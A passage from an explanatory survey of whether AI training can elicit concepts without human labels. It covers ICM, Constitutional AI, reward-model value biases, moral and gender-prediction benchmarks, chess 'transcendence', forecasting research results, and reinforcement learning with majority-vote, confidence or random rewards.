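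The variant drops the random starting labels, the overall score and the step that accepts or rejects each change. This makes it close to the bootstrapping with consistency that Shrivastava and colleagues later tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training a model on its own consistent answers than for ICM's search.

Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on the final labels and used it to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

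### Results against human labels

On average, the two assistants did equally well. The label-free assistant was better on chat and safety, and the one trained with human labels was better on maths and code. The average depends on the mix of test prompts, so more programming questions would have favoured the human labels.

The reward models differed more clearly. Wen and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With 5,000 pairs, the label-free reward model averaged 0.69 when built on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 on Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model trained on human labels scored slightly lower with Haiku but higher with Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of maths, most of the reward models were near chance, while the Sonnet model with 5,000 human labels reached 0.66.

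That last result limits the relocation claim. If pretraining had supplied everything the labels contain, and the label-free method had elicited all of it, human labels would have added nothing. Wen and colleagues accept that a label-free method cannot exceed what the model already knows, but expect its disadvantage to disappear as models improve. They also note that human labels are often scarce. Training on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet.

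The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported a clearer advantage for label-free training, using weaker models. Claude 3 Haiku labelled about 6,000 examples with ICM. A reward model trained on those examples then labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000, and a final reward model was trained on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. After 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant trained with the label-free reward model won 60% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. But the human-supervised assistant was a weak opponent, since the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, beat it 92% of the time. With a stronger base model and longer training, the label-free and human-supervised assistants tied.

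### Where people still entered

| Human input | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| The sentence | The concept to apply |
| The prompts | The situations the assistant learned from |
| The paired responses | The differences that a label could express |
| The consistency rule | The requirement that A and B cannot each be better than the other |
| The judging model | The standard for comparing the finished assistants |

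What the labels can teach depends on the paired responses. If both responses in every pair were polite, no labelling could teach politeness. The pairs came from a dataset Anthropic assembled to train its own assistants. In the company's earlier preference data, models wrote both responses. If the newer data is similar, many of the responses probably came from models already trained on human feedback.

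The judge was a production reward model for Claude 4 Opus and was not used to train the label-free assistant. The two assistants tied by a standard that Anthropic had already built for its products. If the label-free assistant had been better in some way that this standard misses, the comparison would not have shown it.

Wen and colleagues write in their blog post that the algorithm "does not obviate the need for human input", such as a task description, because it gives developers limited control over the result. In the paper they add that people would still need to check whether the model interprets the description as they intended.

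The first version of the description, "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?", is 53 characters long, or 424 bits at eight bits per character, whereas labels for 5,000 pairs can hold up to 5,000 bits. The sentence doesn't define any of its three adjectives, so the model must already have the concept it refers to.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had replaced some labels with written descriptions three years earlier. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using 16 short written principles and no human labels for harmfulness. They still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

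The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness responds to a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, another model, usually one with no post-training, reads a conversation, a principle and two possible responses, A and B. The probabilities it gives to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next token become the label. The researchers collected 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with human comparisons for helpfulness, and then proceeded as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for both qualities.

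One example shows how much the principles leave out. A user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model at first agrees. It is then told to identify anything harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The instruction does not mention privacy, so the model must have learned elsewhere that invading it is a harm. This model had already been trained to be helpful, which may have contributed. The labels in the second stage are clearer evidence of what pretraining contributes, because they came from a pretrained model's own probabilities for which response was less harmful.

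Another principle is to prefer the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. It describes a kind of person familiar from human writing and doesn't define harm. Bai and colleagues also found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers. More principles should have helped if each one taught the model something new about harm, so this result is consistent with the principles mostly pointing to the same concept.

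*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) took this further with a constitution whose only principle was to do what is best for humanity. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of the approach, the resulting model detected harmfulness better than one trained with RLHF, though specific principles gave developers more control over particular behaviours. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that a model uses its training data to interpret a phrase like "good for humanity". This may favour the perspectives best represented in that data, and developers may not notice until people are using the model.

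Bai and colleagues remark that their principles contain so few bits that those bits are worth studying carefully. That is an advantage over tens of thousands of private labels, which nobody could read through. But it applies only to the principles, because the rest of what "harmful" means is in the model's weights, where nobody can read it as a list.

Besides the principles, people wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, the examples that showed the model how to criticise and rewrite, and the examples of the labelling task. Anthropic's current document for the same purpose, *Claude's Constitution*, is far longer than the 16 principles and explains its reasons in detail. Askell and Carlsmith still rely on what the model has absorbed. In the preface, they expect it to use human concepts by default "given the role of human text in Claude's training".

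The three adjectives in Wen and colleagues' sentence may also have a more specific meaning than their ordinary one. "Helpful, honest and harmless" was an established phrase in AI research by 2022, and Bai and colleagues published their principles and example prompts online. A web corpus collected after that could well contain explanations of the phrase and conversations illustrating it. Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data could include such material even though it does not include the 5,000 pairs.

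### The same labels on different base models

If much of what a reward model favors comes from pretraining, reward models trained from two different base models should differ even when the human labels are identical. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using small Llama and Gemma models. They trained a reward model from each with the same preferences and settings, then used it to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, in one word.

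Reward models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way. The two reward models converged only after training on roughly 100,000 or more human preferences, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

This may partly explain why the two assistants tied. With only 5,000 human labels, the human-supervised reward model may also have taken most of its values from the base model. This inference is tentative because Christian and colleagues trained much smaller models and scored single words rather than full responses. They also did not vary the pretraining text, so they could not say what in it made one family of models favour freedom and the other favour love.

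### Moral judgments from base models

Helpfulness depends partly on what a particular user wants. Moral judgment is a harder test of the claim that a base model needs no teaching. Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM on four base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B), using samples from two collections of moral judgments. Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million everyday judgments, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS has over 130,000 short scenarios, and the researchers sampled from four categories, which were common sense, duty, justice and utility.

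On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. With zero-shot prompting, the smaller Llama model was only slightly better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. Chat versions of the models also did worse than ICM. Fine-tuning on ICM labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. But according to the paper, the models fine-tuned on human labels were chat models, while those fine-tuned on ICM labels were base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

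Accuracy on ETHICS varied with the type of judgment. For the smaller Llama model, ICM raised it from 65% to 86% on common sense and from about 58% to 80% on duty and justice, but only from 52% to 60% on utility. Mistral rose from 67% to 96% on common sense and from 49% to 60% on utility. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak results on utility to how hard it is to weigh consequences for several people. Yet their sample question asks which of two afternoons with a younger brother was more pleasant, which involves little weighing. Another possible explanation is that people write verdicts on bad behaviour far more often than they rank pleasant afternoons. That would fit the applied-concept version of the relocation claim, though nobody has measured how often either occurs in the pretraining data.

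The pretraining data may have included some of the verdicts themselves. The longer common-sense cases in ETHICS come from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and others vote on who was in the wrong. Web pretraining data could contain the same posts along with their replies. Norm Bank also includes the common-sense part of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks are not fully independent.

In a further experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues used ICM to label 4,000 Norm Bank examples and built a reward model from them with 71.3–75.4% accuracy. An assistant trained with this reward model won 71.7% of its comparisons with one trained on human labels. The researchers do not name the judge of these comparisons, and they left the experiment out of the version in the conference proceedings.

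### Effects on social bias

To measure bias, Alizadeh and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, which gives 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models gave the wrong answer to 11.97% of them, chat models to 9.85% and ICM to 4.1%. The improvement was greatest for categories such as race, appearance and social class, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

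This is a large reduction, but the test suits ICM unusually well. The correct answer depends only on the right, not the group, so 213 nearly identical claims should all get the same label. ICM selects for labels that can be predicted from similar examples, and this alone would push it towards treating every group alike. But it still had to find the correct answer for most of the rights.

Some of the errors may not reflect bias. A model that rejects the claim that people from North Korea have the right to be presumed innocent could be describing how courts there work. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" greatly reduced errors in all the models, which fits this explanation. Alizadeh and colleagues take the reduction as a sign that the models have learned people's aspirations against bias.

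### Whose judgments?

The researchers conclude that base models have "latent moral reasoning capacities", but their accuracy figures measure only agreement with particular people. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what its crowdworkers believed, not as a standard of right and wrong. English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the short scenarios in ETHICS, and the dataset's creators discarded ambiguous cases, for example by requiring four out of five workers to agree.

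A model could score well on these benchmarks by reasoning about morality or by predicting what such workers would say. Contested cases might help distinguish the two, but the filtering removed many of them. The distinction matters less for the relocation claim, since we would expect a model to predict the workers' answers well if human text supplied the judgments.

Base models can also reproduce more than one group's values. When Mahbub and colleagues named an American political affiliation in the prompt, predictions of that group's survey answers were 81.9% accurate with examples labelled by ICM and 81.0% accurate with examples that had the real answers. Accuracy improved significantly over zero-shot prompting for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents. On open-ended political questions, the model's answers represented Democrats well without examples, while examples improved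 the answers for Republicans and Independents. An instruction-tuned model wrote these open-ended answers, so post-training may explain part of the difference.

Mahbub and colleagues caution that patterns in text are only a proxy for what people value. If a prompt asks what is moral or harmless without naming a group, the model's training determines whose values it applies, and it is unclear who is accountable for judgments that nobody chose.

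## Guessing a blogger's gender: accuracy above that of human judges

The moral benchmarks counted an answer as right when it matched what a group of people had said. To test ICM where a model might do better than people, Wen and colleagues chose a task whose answer is recorded but hard for readers to guess. They showed a base model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. With ICM, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right about 80% of the time, while human judges were right about 60%. The aim was to measure an ability the model already had, not to make AI better at identifying writers.

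### The posts and the annotators

The posts come from Bar-Ilan University's *The Blog Authorship Corpus*. Researchers gathered its 681,288 posts by 19,320 bloggers from blogger.com in August 2004. Each blogger has a separate file, and the file's name includes the blogger's self-reported gender and age.

Wen and colleagues hired five native speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and each judged 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. These figures are probably averages over individual annotators, because 53.8% matches 129 correct out of the five annotators' 240 training labels, and no majority vote over 48 pairs can produce it.

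Accuracy was 79.7% with ICM labels, 80.5% with golden labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. Prompts containing the annotators' labels produced lower accuracy than ICM.

With only 100 test pairs, the annotators' score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, but even the top of that range is well below 80%. Five freelancers are too few to show how well people can do, though. Business Insider's *You will probably be stereotyped if you use these words* reports a study in which people guessed gender from tweets with 76% accuracy. Scores on tweets and blog posts are not directly comparable, but 60% is not a general limit on human ability.

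### A smaller gap to close

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the task in 2026 and measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75% for the base model, compared with the 65% that Wen and colleagues had reported. Accuracy with golden labels in the prompt was about 78% rather than 80%, which left a gap of about 3 points, instead of 15, for a label-free method to close. Shrivastava and colleagues do not know why the scores differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason.

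Bootstrapping closed the gap when it either kept only confident predictions or enforced consistency. The official ICM code did not close it, as its labels reached about 65% accuracy and then fell to about 60%, well below the model's accuracy when given only the task description.

A model that scores 75% without any examples already beats the annotators by 15 points, so most of its advantage over them comes from pretraining, and ICM adds little.

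### Judgments, records and unnoticed regularities

If pretraining supplied the ability, human text must have contained something more useful than the annotators' guesses. Such text can contain three kinds of information about a blogger's gender.

| Kind of information | Example | What limits its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment | A reader comments that a post sounds like a man's | How well readers judge |
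| A record | A blogger's profile says "male" | Whether the blogger filled it in truthfully |
| An unnoticed regularity | Bloggers whose profiles say "male" use certain words more often, and nobody has remarked on it | How much text there is, and how well the model learns from it |

Judgments by readers like the annotators would be a poor source of supervision. Bloggers' own statements are a better one, because bloggers know their gender and often mention it. A model that reads many posts alongside such statements can learn which ways of writing go with which gender, even if no reader ever made the connection.

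Schler, Koppel and colleagues had already reported in *Effects of age and gender on blogging* that a blog's vocabulary can reveal its author's age and gender. Argamon, Koppel and colleagues concluded in *Mining the Blogosphere* that male and female bloggers differ mainly in whether their writing is directed outwards or inwards. Llama may have learned from summaries of this research as well as from the blogs. But the researchers found these patterns by comparing word counts with bloggers' own statements of their age and gender, so the published findings also depend on those records.

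The corpus is free to download, so the test posts could have been in Llama's pretraining data, along with the file names that give each blogger's gender. However, a model that had memorised most of the genders should score close to 100%, and Llama reached only 80.5% even with golden labels. Memorisation may have helped on some pairs but probably does not explain the overall result.

The bloggers had described themselves as "male" or "female", so the result fits the applied-concept version of the relocation claim if self-descriptions count. It fits much less well if people must have judged gender from writing style. That stricter version could be consistent with the result only if many poor judgments can combine into a good one.

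### How poor judges can form a good majority

They can, if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each judge is right on 60% of pairs, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The probability that a majority of five is right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

More judges do better still:

| Number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
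| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 17 | 80% |
| 101 | 98% |

The combined judgments of seventeen independent people, each no more accurate than the annotators, would match ICM. The annotators' low score therefore does not rule out human judgment as the source of the supervision.

The weak point is the assumption that judges err independently. If the same stereotype misleads every judge on the same 40% of pairs, the majority is right on 60%, however many judges vote. Participants in the study of tweets did share stereotypes, associating love, friendship and family with women, and sports and politics with men. Daniel Preotiuc-Pietro, one of the researchers, told Business Insider that the stereotypes were "generally correct but were exaggerated". *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) also found that people's inferences from tweets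 differ systematically from the facts. Voting cannot remove an exaggeration that most voters share, so records remain the more likely source of the model's accuracy.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

The way a language model chooses its output can have the same effect as a vote. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Transcendence* by training small models to predict the next character in records of human chess games. Each model's training data contained moves and results but no player ratings, and included only games by players up to a certain rating.

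A setting called temperature determines how the model chooses a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the players did. Near 0, it almost always plays their most common move. If three of five players find a good move in some position and the other two make different blunders, the model blunders 40% of the time at temperature 1 and almost never near 0.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, when every player contributes equally to every position, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best player in its data, because its expected score is the average of the players' scores. But at a temperature of 0.001, a model trained on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the model avoids occasional blunders.

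The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not varied enough, and they found that its training games had less variety of moves in common positions. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Better players share more of their errors, and voting preserves shared errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

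### Choosing and combining sources

A model can also do better than its sources by relying on different ones for different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places, so that pretraining could not supply the facts.

When the experts' errors were random, 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts were enough to train a model to over 80% accuracy. This worked without a majority because, for each fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones.

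Next, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a specialty. A model could become almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Bloggers resemble these specialists because each knows their own gender, and people state their own gender far more reliably than readers guess it.

The hardest test required combining two facts when no single expert knew both. The model's accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and rose above 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues say their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. Learning an unnoticed link between style and gender may be closer to that kind of discovery than to any of the three effects they tested, since no blogger has to know any part of the link.

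Models can sometimes also estimate how far to trust each source. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune a language model on unreliable labels and estimate each annotator's expertise, given only who provided each label. The method treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, which describes careless annotators reasonably well but not annotators who share a stereotype.

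### Predicting research results

Scientific papers report both what their authors expected and what happened. If models learn from the reported results, they might predict new ones better than experts do.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave models and 171 neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one real and one with the findings changed. The models chose the version whose text was more predictable to them and were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for the neuroscientists and 66.2% for those with the most expertise on the item. Base models did better than their chat versions.

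The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, which suggests they weren't just recognising edited text. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. People and models mostly found different items hard. The correlation in difficulty was 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. There would probably be more overlap if the models had simply learned neuroscientists' intuitions.

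A later study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did well on this test. People do not learn neuroscience that way, which suggests that the models rely on statistical patterns rather than reading as people do. But reversed text contains the same facts and opinions, so the experiment does not show which of these the models used.

The contrast between judgments and records is clearest in another paper led by Jiaxin Wen, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The task was to predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better in experiments. Without further training, GPT-4.1's accuracy was close to chance. After fine-tuning on the published outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, it reached 77% on ideas that appeared after its training data ended.

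The researchers compared a system built on this model with human experts on 45 pairs. The system was right on 64.4%, a majority vote of five experts on 48.9%, and the best expert for each topic on 60.0%. With so few pairs, the system's lead over the best experts is two correct answers. Voting did not help the experts, probably because they had little knowledge to combine. On average, they agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

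The fine-tuning used labels, so this is not label-free elicitation. It shows that recorded outcomes can teach a model something that expert opinion would not, and that pretraining on the research literature was not enough for the model to make these predictions when prompted.

Models do not outperform experts on every task. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, using a mixture of multiple-choice, numerical and written answers. Models scored 14–26% and experts about 20%. The experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcomes. The strongest models tested are now at least a generation old.

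More recently, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on economics studies whose results came out after its training data ended. The model read the studies' plans and forecast the size of each effect. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Vivalt did not ask people the same questions, so this is evidence of accurate forecasting but not of an advantage over experts.

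### Why human data does not set a human ceiling

The argument for a ceiling rests on the assumption that a model trained on human text can only repeat what some person would have said. The chess models are a counterexample because they suppress errors that individual players make, and Abreu and colleagues' models are another because they draw on many specialists. Records weaken the assumption further because their accuracy does not depend on anyone's skill at guessing. A blogger's profile can be right even if no reader could infer what it says, and a published measurement can contradict what the researchers expected.

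The pretraining and human-data versions of the relocation claim are both compatible with accuracy above that of human judges. The base model's high zero-shot score supports the pretraining version. The human-data version is plausible, since the blogs and the bloggers' statements about themselves are human data, but nobody has trained a comparable model without them. The applied-concept version holds only if it covers records as well as judgments. That broader version is easier to defend but less informative, because it no longer implies that a label-free method recovers human opinion.

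Not every concept has records, however. For harmlessness, there may be nothing to appeal to beyond what people judge to be harmful.

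## Reinforcement learning with random or self-generated rewards

Bloggers' profiles and published measurements can be right where human judges are wrong. Mathematics has a similar advantage, because a program can check a model's final answer against an answer key. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of that check as the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that most open reasoning models now depend on this method. Researchers have since replaced the answer key with the model's own answers, or even coin tosses, and some models still improved.

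### How a checker's reward trains a model

At each step of RLVR, the model writes several solutions to the same problem. A program called a verifier gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

advantage of solution i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

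Suppose a model writes four solutions to the problem about Maya's pencils. Three end in 30, the right answer, and earn a reward of 1, and one ends in 18 and earns 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. Training makes every token of the right solutions slightly more probable and every token of the wrong one less probable. The reward doesn't indicate which step of the wrong solution is wrong. If all four solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

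### Sharpening

Two common methods need no answer key. One rewards each solution whose final answer matches the majority of the model's own answers. The other rewards confidence, for example the average log-probability the model assigned to the tokens of its solution. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that both methods make a model give its most likely answers more often, an effect they call sharpening.

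For the majority vote, let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. He and colleagues calculate the best new value of p when moving away from the current model carries a penalty of strength β:

new p = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p / (1 − p), by e^(1/β). Suppose each round doubles the odds, and the model gives only two answers to Maya's problem, 30 and 18. The table shows how often it gives 30, the right answer.

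| Round | If 30 starts as the majority | If 18 starts as the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

The same update produces both columns. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, but if each one raises the probability of the model's initial majority answer and that answer stays in the majority, the model still ends up always giving it. In one test, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a confidence reward on 25 maths problems, one at a time. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. On the other three, it changed whether the favoured answer was correct.

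Majority voting can work well even when many majority answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 18 three times and five other wrong answers once each. The majority label, 18, is wrong, but the five rewards of 0 are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of majority labels were right at the start of training, yet 92% of rewards were. The 92% overstates how well the method works, since training on the eight answers in the example would still make 18 more likely. Even so, the overall gains can be large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 on the AIME 2024 competition problems after training on its own majority answers.

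### Early gains and later collapse

When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 problems, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training with true rewards. Later, the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another while their accuracy fell. They tuned the settings of five label-free rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

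Some rewards also had their own faults. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, which favours short solutions. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token solution scores 0.35 and a 100-token solution scores less than 0.0001. The model trained with this reward became too brief. Rewards for low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

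Training on 512 or more problems caused collapse, but training on 32 or 128 did not. In one run, the model improved on other competition problems even though nearly all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong, so it cannot have improved by learning the right answers to those 32. He et al. suggest that sharpening on one problem spreads to others, and helps wherever the model's majority answer is already right.

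He and colleagues therefore propose using the time to collapse as a measure of a model's prior, meaning how well its confidence matches correctness before training. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agreed with the true ones. Seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families took between 14 and 195 steps to reach this point, and those that took longer gained more from training with true rewards, though the sample is small. They say the measure needs no correct answers, but comparing the rewards with the true ones does require them.

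A little outside information can prevent collapse. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented it when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. Similarly, four survey answers corrected ICM's predictions for Nigeria.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with progressively worse rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps and tested it on MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model scored 49.4% before training.

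| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, instead of 0.5, eventually raised Qwen's accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or became worse. Even for Qwen, the effect was much weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. True rewards were clearly better on that test than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

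GRPO compares each solution with its group, so if most of the solutions that random rewards favour are right, most of the ones they penalise are too. The two effects cancel on average, so random rewards don't help simply because most of the solutions they reward are right.

The training did change how the model worked. Before training, 65% of its solutions included Python code, which it could not run. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then skipped the training and made the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of a Llama model by more than 20 points.

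Some of the 21.4-point gain may reflect a poor starting prompt. A follow-up post by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's performance on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with Qwen's default prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format greatly lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least outperform the untrained model with a good prompt, since prompting requires no training.

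### Clipping, contamination or strength?

In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit how far training moves a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once the probability passes either limit, clipping ignores updates that would move it further away but keeps those that would move it back. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below its lower limit but cannot exceed its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability can be greater than 1. On balance, clipping therefore raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, which would strengthen habits such as writing Python.

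Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't settle the question, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, while even a small correction can build up over hundreds of steps if it keeps pushing in the same direction. The runs without clipping are better evidence, though Shao and colleagues found that models could improve or get worse by chance in such runs.

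Wu and colleagues blame contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500.

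It is less clear that memorisation explains the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues tested this on new, program-generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Performance improved steadily only with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable. But besides being new, these problems differ from competition problems in being long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, so the result does not isolate the effect of contamination.

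Chen and colleagues favour model strength as the explanation for why random rewards help some models, since a stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions that a random reward could reinforce. In their experiments, a Llama model further trained on a stronger model's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model did not make similar gains. The Llama result does not rule out contamination, since they report signs of it in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

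Their theory also explains less than it seems to. If n of G solutions are right, the useful signal that random rewards destroy is, on average,

expected loss = n(G − n) / G

With 16 solutions, this is 4 when 8 are right and 3 when 12 are right. But it is also 3 when only 4 are right, and in every case it equals the whole signal that true rewards would have supplied. The formula can explain why training fluctuates less in strong models, but not why they improve. In a counterexample from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026), an OLMo 3 model's score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% after 400 steps of training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts.

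### Two checkpoints, identical answers

If a model's own answers determined what it gained from random rewards, two models trained on the same answers should gain equally. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this with two published checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2 7B. One was saved at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other 5 billion tokens into mid-training on a curated mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of solutions to synthetic word problems. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards, 16 times for each pairing of checkpoint and set.

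| Solutions written by | Checkpoint trained | Initial accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets, so the model must account for at least part of the difference. The best runs made impressive gains, but the average run gained far less, and picking out the best runs requires an answer key.

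Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 checkpoints on solutions the checkpoints had generated themselves, and found three stages. After 34 billion tokens, neither true nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, true rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. Their effect was unstable during mid-training, where they raised average accuracy by more than 10 points at only three of the twelve checkpoints and lowered it by 11.8 at another.

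Training with random rewards could raise accuracy even when there were no problems to solve. The researchers trained a later checkpoint, which started at 20.5% accuracy, on strings of random tokens in place of questions. When an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning came before the tokens, the best run reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. Training therefore probably strengthened a general way of responding to maths prompts. Mao and colleagues accept that the model may simply have become more reliable at producing answers it could already reach.

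### Rewards that teach new behaviour

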